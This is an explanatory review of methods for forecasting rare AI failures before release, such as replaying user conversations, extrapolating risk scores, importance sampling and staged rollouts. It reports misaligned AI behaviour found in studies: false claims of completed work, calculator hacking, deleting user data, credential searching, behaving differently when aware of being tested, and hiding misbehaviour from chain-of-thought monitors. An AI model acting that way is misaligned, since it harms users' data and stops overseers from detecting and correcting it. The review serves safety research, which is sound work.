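Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of its conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

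This is a surprisingly good result for conversations two or three years old, but a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 will miss many changes between successive models. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which the graders rely on to judge misalignment. Hiding it raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

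*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations also provoked calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. That match was lucky, since errors for the six categories most relevant to agents, which include calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

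Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to check each reply for anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool that stages serious temptations and conflicts. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven models in the same order.

This suggests that ordinary chat can reveal how a model behaves under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll offer a more cautious explanation. Common faults such as poor refusals and made-up facts may largely determine the overall Petri score too, so the agreement would show only that both methods measure general quality. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They found almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but this doesn't rule out that bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

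### Why this was not a contest with red-teaming

Whether replayed conversations beat adversarial prompts depends on what the developer wants to know. Williams and colleagues compared them at forecasting failure rates in ordinary use, which Challenging Prompts were not designed to do. Their mix of topics and situations reflects old failures rather than current use, and converting their results to a real rate depends on three earlier models.

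Most of the simulation's advantage for GPT-5.4 came from three of the nine categories: sexual content, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The fitted line therefore predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, while the simulation predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4. A fixed set of old failures can stop being informative once a developer has addressed them, while users keep finding other ways to make the model fail.

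Challenging Prompts did slightly better on harassment, self-harm and violence. The comparison shows that the prompts predict failure rates less reliably, but they may still contain some useful information about those rates.

Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a live red team can adapt to the new model's answers. The study did not test how well a red team forecasts failure rates. It also did not compare how many new types of failure a red team and the simulation find with the same budget. It therefore provides no evidence that deployment simulation finds more failures than red-teaming, or finds them sooner.

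Red-teaming has an advantage for severe failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for the oversampling. OpenAI calls simulation "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing.

A fairer test would use each method on the same unreleased model to list failures and forecast how often each would occur. After release, the developer could check how many real failures each list had missed. Red teams would probably be good at listing failures and bad at forecasting their rates, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

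### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now uses the method before releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations to both models and compared the two simulations. This is a sensible change because the ratio between the models' failure rates stays right even if the simulated environment makes a failure look half as common for both. The comparison doesn't help if the environment affects the two models differently.

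The simulation predicted that sexual content violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found no other significant change in disallowed content and concluded that the model met its standard. It used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

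For misalignment, OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. The audit found no new type of failure, and the simulation produced no calculator hacking. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, the lack of calculator hacking is only mildly reassuring, though OpenAI has since changed the simulation. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations to GPT-5.5, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 for misalignment and 1.2 for disallowed content.

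One advantage of the method is that the developer can check its forecasts against real traffic once the model is in use. OpenAI has not managed this consistently. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time of the GPT-5.6 card it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It says it will prioritise making such checks possible in future.

OpenAI has partly checked how well replays predict the behaviour of agents. It replayed internal coding sessions and found that GPT-5.6 Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitors of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI did not publish the rates, so outsiders can't tell how closely they matched. It also warns that the results are better evidence of risk in internal use than in public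 use. After release, some users lost their home directories, which at least fits the kind of carelessness that the simulation had suggested would become more common.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for serious misalignment (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. If the tasks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

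The simulated sessions were less convincing than those in the original study. A judge running on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% in the original study, though the two studies used different judges. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised a test, but doesn't rule out awareness that the model never wrote down.

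OpenAI's monitor may miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of GPT-5.6 Sol's, because it relies partly on the chain of thought and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour there. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are obvious even without the chain of thought, but subtler ones are not. If the monitor's recall were only about half as high for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models would have the same true failure rate.

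## Can the rate of a failure too rare for any pilot be estimated?

A developer who replays 200,000 conversations has a 2% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million replies. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates from much smaller samples. One method extrapolates from the inputs that come closest to causing a failure. Another samples from an altered source in which failures are common, then corrects for the alteration. Both can work well for a failure that the developer has already defined, but neither can detect a kind of input that nobody has sampled.

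### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If a model passes a test of 1,000 queries, some of those queries may still have come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues use these differences. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to −0.83 at 10%. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

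log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. To forecast the riskiest of n future queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ = −(log n + b) / a.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The maxima of many kinds of random quantity approach one of three distributions. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue informally that elicitation scores should behave this way, but their main evidence is that the line usually fits.

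In an invented example, the line from a test of 1,000 queries gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query. Then a is about −3.32 and b about −14.28. For 100,000 queries, the formula gives a score of −0.83, so the riskiest query should cause a failure about 10% of the time. Each tenfold increase in queries here halves the exponent, from −8 at 100 queries to −4, −2 and then −1 at 100,000. Yet a developer who collected one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

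If the line held for even rarer queries, the failure rate would be about 6 in a million replies, which means a 43% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 replies. About 99% of that rate would come from queries riskier than the one-in-1,000 query, and the test set would contain only about one of those.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. The researchers mostly measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, a measurement that takes little compute. They compared the fitted line with a simpler forecast that assumes all the scores follow a bell curve.

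| Quantity forecast | Average error of the fitted line | Average error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure among all queries | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

A factor of 47 is less bad than it sounds, because it is an average over many settings and the probabilities themselves were often tiny. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. That rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the bell curve's in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

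A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and counted any reply that contained the key information, however the model phrased it. The average error for the riskiest query fell to a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but one in the larger set did, the forecast correctly predicted this three-quarters of the time.

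They also tested behaviour that nobody had asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its weights elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. For the system prompt most likely to produce the bad answer, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

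The forecasts covered sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set, but a service that answers a billion queries a day handles a million times as many as a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but checking it at that scale would have cost too much. The forecast also depends on only ten scores. In the invented example, if the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 10% to about 1%.

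Red teams could use these forecasts to choose tools. Jones and colleagues asked whether a red team with a fixed budget would find a riskier query by generating many with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Picking by forecast was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct 79% of the time.

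### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of the error to noise that affects every model in the same way and tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but that score varies a lot from sample to sample, and its rarity averages about one in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. This gap is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, so the fitted line makes risk rise too quickly with the number of queries.

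The forecast can also be too high or too low if the true curve bends away from a straight line. The largest underestimates come from a rare kind of input that the test set happens to lack.

Suppose that, in the invented example, one query in 10,000 belongs to a separate kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries would have a 90% chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and the line would still forecast a failure rate of 6 in a million, even though the rare queries alone would add 50 failures per million replies.

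An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* called overestimation the typical case and "the safety-favorable direction". A test on real prompts in the later version makes this less reassuring. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050, an extrapolation of less than one order of magnitude.

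Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, rather than change the forecast, so that a line fitted to a small set of inputs correctly predicts the highest scores in a larger set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. It also made the model much less likely to reveal the password, but only because the researchers had guarded against an obvious shortcut. Without that protection, the forecast improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs large sets of inputs that include the rare kind, so developers can't use it to prepare for a kind of input they don't know about.

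### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids the wait for failures by drawing replies from an altered model that fails often. Write P(y) for the probability that the original model gives reply y to a certain input, Q(y) for the altered model's probability of giving the same reply, and h(y) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. After k replies from the altered model, the estimate of the original model's elicitation probability is

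(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ), summed over the k replies.

The ratio P/Q is the weight. It serves the same purpose as the weights that convert testers' results into users' results, but a developer with both models can calculate it exactly.

Suppose a model can respond to a particular request with either of two destructive commands. It gives the first with probability 2 in a million and the second with probability 8 in a million, so its elicitation probability is 1 in 100,000. An altered version gives the first command 10% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Dividing each command's original probability by its altered one gives a weight of 0.00002 for both. About 500 of 1,000 replies from the altered model are failures, so the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The error is typically about 3%. The developer would need about 100 million replies from the original model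 to be that precise.

This works so well because the altered model makes both commands more likely by the same factor. Suppose instead that it gives the first command in half of its replies but the second in only one of every 10,000. The weights become 0.000004 and 0.08. In about 90% of runs of 1,000 replies, the second command never appears, and the estimate is 2 in a million, which is five times too low. In another 9%, it appears once, and the estimate is 82 in a million, which is eight times too high. The average over many runs is still exactly right, but no single run gives an estimate close to the true rate.

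A developer can't easily recognise a bad run, either. When the second command never appears, all the failures have the same weight, so a check for unstable weights finds nothing wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the central difficulty in designing the altered model, which has to make failures more common without neglecting any of the likely ways the original model fails.

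Long outputs make the problem worse. A model generates text in short pieces called tokens, and the weight of a reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token reply is off from 1 by a factor of about 21,000, and an agent's session can be far longer.

The judge also has to be very accurate. In the first example, half of the altered model's replies are harmless, and each has a weight of about 2 because the original model gives harmless replies nearly all the time. If the judge wrongly flags just one of them, that mistake adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true rate.

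### What importance sampling has measured

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the method to five small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took its most likely answer to each one. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

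They created the altered model by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushed it towards harmful replies. To limit the importance weights, they mixed in the original model's probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first part of a reply. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. On small sets of leading but harmless questions, the method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which are closer to the failures that ordinary users meet.

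Rewording a request often changed the estimated risk enormously. The estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack, it was 28%. A developer who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would know very little about the risk from users who ask the same thing in their own words.

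The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm the lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

Yang and colleagues tried to solve this by choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They trained the altered model's weights with a signal that rewards progress towards the event, so they needed no examples of the event to start. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. For one type of event, whether particular tokens appear in the output, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities between one in 10 million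 and one in a billion, even with training included.

This is good evidence that the mathematics works at very low probabilities. But it is much easier to judge whether a word appears than whether an agent has deceived its user, and these models are far smaller than the ones people now use as agents.

### Extrapolating from an altered model

Researchers can also estimate the rate by extrapolating from an altered model. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the original Qwen 3 4B with a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They mixed the two models' scores for each token in fixed proportions. They began with a blend close to the original and added more of the altered model until the blend complied with a harmful request at least half the time. Then they worked back towards the original, measuring how often each blend complied.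 Below 50%, the logarithm of this rate fell in roughly a straight line, which they extended to the original model.

For example, suppose a blend that is 40% original complies 10% of the time, and one that is 60% original complies 1% of the time. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with every further 20 points, the forecast for the original model is one in 10,000. A few hundred replies from each blend are enough to estimate the trend.

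Pernice and Aranguri's headline result, 30 times fewer samples, measures how well their method tells two groups of requests apart, which is narrower than how accurately it estimates the rate. They took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, and divided them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries and those it never complied with. Their method told the two groups apart as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. It also beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the altered model without the tuning in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

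A commenter on their post described how the line could mislead. Suppose the original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million replies and a buffoon once in 100,000. The altered model often says numbskull but almost never says buffoon. As the blend moves towards the altered model, only "numbskull" becomes more common, so extending the line back to the original model gives an estimate of one in a million, when the true rate of insults is 11 times as high. Importance sampling fails for the same reason when the altered model rarely produces one kind of failure.

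In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) needed replies from only one altered model. They compared a model before and after safety training, then exaggerated the difference in the opposite direction until failures were common. In their main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its timing. In one batch of 1,024 replies from the exaggerated model, 124 failed.

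The batch gives one point on the line, but they also needed the slope. For each failed reply, they could calculate how quickly its probability would change if they exaggerated the difference slightly more or less. Averaging these figures over the failed replies gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate at that point. They chose how far to exaggerate using an unlabelled scan, which required no judged replies.

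Of the 41 estimates by Reichherzer and colleagues, 37 were within a factor of three of rates they had measured directly, and the method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 judged replies. They also compared extrapolation with importance sampling on the same data. Importance sampling was more accurate for short pieces of code, where there was only one way to fail. For longer functions, which could fail in several ways, it was sometimes far off, and extrapolation avoided the largest errors. Most conduct failures by agents are probably closer to the longer-function case. A developer could use both methods and treat a large disagreement as a warning, but if the altered model never produces one kind of failure, both estimates will leave it out.

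### Rewriting stories until they become strange

Dorman and Gillman, physicists at the University of Nottingham, adapted a method for studying rare events in molecules. They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and asked how often it writes hard-to-read text. Every story began with the same 16 tokens about a rhinoceros in a forest.

Their method starts with one story, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours harder text. Over many thousands of steps, the stories drift towards reading levels that the model would almost never produce by itself. The researchers repeated this with ten strengths of preference for harder text and ten for easier text, then combined the results, correcting for the preference, to recover the original model's probabilities.

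Dorman and Gillman gave ordinary sampling the same budget as the rewriting method, about 400 million tokens, or 4.2 million stories. The rewriting method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower, with narrower error margins for the rarest stories. Doubling the number of steps still changed some of those estimates substantially, so they claim only that the order of magnitude is likely to be right. Many of the rare stories consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, which counts as difficult because it makes very long words.

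The basic method works from the model's outputs alone, so outsiders could use it without access to the weights. But it needs a score that rises gradually as the text gets closer to the event. Reading level is such a score, whereas an agent may give no sign beforehand that it is about to wipe the wrong machine. Yang and colleagues tried the Nottingham method on their own events, but it produced no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000. They think it struggles to reach rare outputs that small changes to ordinary text don't lead to.

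### One input or all of them

Most of these estimates concern one input at a time, so they give an elicitation probability and not a failure rate.

Suppose two models both fail once in a million replies. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every input, while the second always fails on one input in a million and never on the rest. If a developer applies perfect importance sampling to the models' replies on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, it will estimate the first model's failure rate correctly, but 99.9% of the time it will estimate zero for the second. In those cases, drawing more replies to the same inputs can't help, because none of those inputs triggers the failure.

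In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the second kind of case. They made three very small models choose the most likely next token every time, so that only the input was random. For each of eight input distributions, such as random fragments of Python code or strings of English words, they asked how often the model would produce a particular token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with about 65,000 runs of the model.

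The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then weighted each one by how probable it was under the original distribution. Activation extrapolation split the model's internal activations into two components, assumed they were independent, and recombined them. This turned 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones without a search for inputs that made the target more likely. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall.

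A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), makes this ranking less certain. Parulekar and Liu point out that importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had handled this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu also found that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events. Their own method, which searches among the activations step by step, was less biased, but activation extrapolation scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. For a catastrophic failure, an overestimate is usually safer than an underestimate, unless it is so high that the developer learns nothing from it.

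This work would be hard to repeat on real use. To calculate a weight, Wu and Hilton needed the exact probability of every input, which they had because they had defined the distributions themselves. Nobody knows the exact probability that a user will send a particular message. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to generate the inputs, but the resulting failure rate would then apply to the messages that model generates, not to those real users send.

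A more practical combination is to draw real inputs at random, measure each one's elicitation probability by importance sampling, and extrapolate across inputs with the line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* takes a step in this direction. The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict how likely the riskiest request in the other 70% was to exceed various levels of risk, and the predictions were accurate. However, they describe the split as random, so most requests in the 70% were probably rewordings of questions that also appeared in the 30%. Predicting the risk from a new kind of question would be much harder. It would also require many replies, since 500 for each of 1,000 inputs comes to half a million.

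### Inputs nobody has sampled

Jones and colleagues extend their line by assuming that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the riskiest ones continue the same trend. Their forecasts therefore don't cover attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. Importance sampling on a single input avoids these assumptions, but only because it leaves out other inputs. Wu and Hilton's version covers a whole distribution, but it has to find the inputs that cause failures, and the distribution has to be the right one.

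More sophisticated statistics can't remove this limit. Schwarzer and Niekum write that if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, "no forecaster observing only common inputs can predict the rare scores". Replayed traffic has the same gap, because it contains only what people asked of earlier models. If an agent would mishandle a certain payroll system that no user has yet connected it to, a forecast from past conversations will leave that failure out.

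Wu and Hilton suggest a way to estimate a failure's rate without finding an example of it. For some systems, a failure's probability is easy to calculate even though finding an input that causes it is practically impossible. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, turns any input into what looks like a random string, so it is easy to calculate how often a random input would give a chosen string, even though nobody can find such an input. If researchers understood a model's internal workings well enough, they might calculate its failure rates in a similar way. So far, they have used activation extrapolation to make only rough estimates, for single tokens in models with at most four layers.

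They also propose making the input distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the model could meet after release. A developer could then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic, even if it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. This estimate would not be a failure rate in ordinary use, because the developer would have chosen the probabilities to cover every possibility rather than to match what people do. A model that fails on one in a billion of these inputs could fail far more often in use if users favour the dangerous ones.

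## How should testing be divided between red teams and staged use?

Forecasts can't cover inputs that nobody has sampled, so a developer also has to watch real use and decide how to divide its effort between that and red-teaming. Software engineers have argued about a similar choice since the 1980s. Usage-based tests, like pilots, draw inputs at random from the mix that engineers expect users to supply. Fault-directed tests, like red-teaming, use inputs that a tester suspects will cause a failure.

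### What the software debate found

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulations to compare random tests, which most engineers had regarded as the worst kind, with tests that take inputs from every part of a program's range. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, report that in one of these simulations, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 tests spread over 25 classes of input, so dividing the inputs into classes gained nothing if each random test took even slightly less effort. They varied the model in many ways and concluded that directed tests have a real advantage only when testers already know where failures are likely.

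These comparisons asked which kind of test was more likely to find any failure at all. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, objected that a tester can find many failures that users would almost never meet. They measured the failure rate that remains after engineers have fixed everything the tests found. Write qᵢ for the failure rate that fault i causes in use and dᵢ for the chance that one test finds it. After T tests, the expected remaining failure rate is

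Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)^T, summed over all faults i.

Usage-based tests run into each fault as often as users would, so for them dᵢ equals qᵢ. If there is only one fault, directed tests are better when d is larger than q. But if a red-team attempt costs as much as 50 pilot sessions, it is the better choice only if it is more than 50 times as likely as one session to find the fault.

When a system has several faults, the better method can change during testing. In one example from Frankl and colleagues, one fault causes a failure in 1 run in 1,000, and 19 others each cause one in 10,000. Directed testing is good at finding the most common fault but very unlikely to find the others. After 400 tests, directed testing leaves 2.26 failures per 1,000 runs and usage-based testing leaves 2.50. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, directed testing still leaves 1.9, while usage-based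 testing leaves 0.7. The tester can't tell when to switch, because that depends on faults nobody has found yet.

Testing methods also differ in consistency, which averages don't show. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) modelled a population of programs, some with large faults and most with many small ones. After 16,384 tests, both methods had cut the average failure rate to about a tenth. However, about 10% of the programs given directed tests still contained a large fault, compared with practically none of those tested the other way. After twice as many tests, directed testing had a much better average, but about 1.2% of its programs still contained a large fault. This matters to a developer that releases many models, because one bad release can do more harm than several slightly better ones prevent.

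These models assume that testers notice every failure, that every fix works without causing new faults, and that the same input always gives the same result. None of these assumptions holds for language models. Missed failures are probably a bigger problem for pilots than for red teams, because a red-teamer knows which failure to look for.

### A mild fault and a severe one

Frankl and colleagues judge a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, though they note that the analysis can be repeated for each level of severity. Severity makes a large difference to the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent falsely reports that work is finished in one session in 1,000, which costs the user $10 in lost time, and destroys irreplaceable data in one session in a million, which costs $100,000. Before any testing, a million sessions would contain about 1,001 failures and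 cause $110,000 of harm, $100,000 of it from the single loss of data.

The developer can run 10,000 tests of either kind. Its red team looks for data loss and finds it once in 2,000 attempts, but it comes across a false report only once in 100,000 attempts.

| Division of the 10,000 tests | Failures left per million sessions | Harm left per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All usage-based | 1 | $99,000 |
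| All red-team | 905 | $9,700 |
| 5,000 of each | 6.5 | $8,200 |
| 2,000 usage-based, 8,000 red-team | 125 | $3,100 |

Testing through ordinary use alone leaves the fewest failures but 90% of the harm. Spending a fifth of the budget on ordinary use and the rest on red-teaming is close to the best possible division, and leaves about a third as much harm as red-teaming alone. This split works well because the mild fault is so easy to find in ordinary use.

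This result depends on the red team's chance of finding the severe fault. If nobody on the team has thought of the situation that causes it, every division of the budget leaves at least about $99,000 of harm. Frankl and colleagues advise against trusting testers' opinions of their own abilities and recommend comparing the performance of their tests with that of usage-based tests. An AI developer could do this with the positive controls that Kaur proposes.

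Some of the usage-based tests don't need real users. Replayed conversations sample ordinary use without hurting anyone, whereas 2,000 live sessions in this example would cause about $220 of expected harm. It makes sense to run the replays and most of the red-teaming first, then use the pilot for whatever only live use can reveal.

### Growing from 1,000 users to a million

Suppose the developer then releases the agent to 1,000 users, followed by 5,000, 50,000 and a million. Each stage lasts a week, with ten sessions per user. The table gives the rule-of-three limit after each week without failures. If the true failure rate equals that limit, the developer should have expected three failures and was lucky to see none. The following week has more sessions, so another week without failures is less likely.

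| Users in a clean week | Sessions | Excludes rates above | Failures the following week at that rate | Harm at $10 each | Harm at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 15 | $150 | $1.5 million |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 30 | $300 | $3 million |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 170,000 | 60 | $600 | $6 million |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 | $30 | $300,000 |

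The number of failures in the week after an expansion is three times the factor by which use grows. The expansion from 50,000 users to a million therefore carries the most risk, even though the developer has more evidence by then than at any earlier expansion. This hardly matters if the failures are mild, but if they are severe, the developer should expand in smaller steps. To keep the harm in the week after each expansion below $1 million, the developer could increase use by a factor of at most about 3.3 each time, so reaching a million users would take six expansions instead of three.

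New failures are likely after each expansion. Under Littlewood and Strigini's weak prior, a system that has passed one stage has a 1/(1 + g) chance of passing the next, where g is the growth factor. For the three expansions here, that is one in 6, one in 11 and one in 21. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a more careful approach in which, before each expansion, the developer calculates a conservative chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period, called the confidence horizon.

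If its monitors are good, a developer that stops at the first failure it detects will have fewer failures than the table suggests. On average, 1/s failures occur up to and including the first detected one, where s is the recall (the share of failures detected). That is two failures at 50% recall and 200 at 0.5% recall, which is a plausible rate for user reports alone. At that lower rate, if 60 failures occurred in the final expansion, the developer would have a 26% chance of hearing about at least one.

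*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes an algorithm that chooses how many users receive a new version at each stage. The company first sets a budget for harm and the chance it will accept of exceeding that budget. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and calculates the largest group for which the risk of exceeding it is small enough. If the company accepts a 5% chance across four stages, each stage can have a 1.3% risk. If no group is small enough, the algorithm gives the new version to nobody. The company can also hold back part of the budget for later stages, in case it changes the product during the rollout.

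Their main model assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve. They argue that this works well for sums over many users and offer an extension for other outcomes. The model still seems a poor fit for a $100,000 loss that occurs once in a million sessions, because early stages will usually contain no such losses. A developer would have to enter a pessimistic failure rate by hand, such as the rule-of-three limit.

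*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a rollout at Uber from 1% of users to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with a day at each stage. It compares three rules for when to move to the next stage: a fixed timetable, enough data to detect a stated deterioration, and an estimate of the risk. A fixed timetable is the easiest to follow but the least suitable for rare failures, because the developer expands the rollout whether or not it has seen enough sessions to detect them. OpenAI's rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o update took only two days.

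### Checking the results every day

A developer can't wait until the end of a stage to look at its results, because users may be harmed in the meantime. But ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look. If the new version is no worse than the old one, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Repeating the test ten times, at even intervals as the data accumulate, raises this to about 19%. Developers who get many false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

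Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that Netflix engineers hoped to catch problems early in canary tests, which are A/B tests for finding defects in new software. To do so, they repeatedly ran statistical tests designed to be used once, which raises the chance of a false alarm. A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often engineers check the results.

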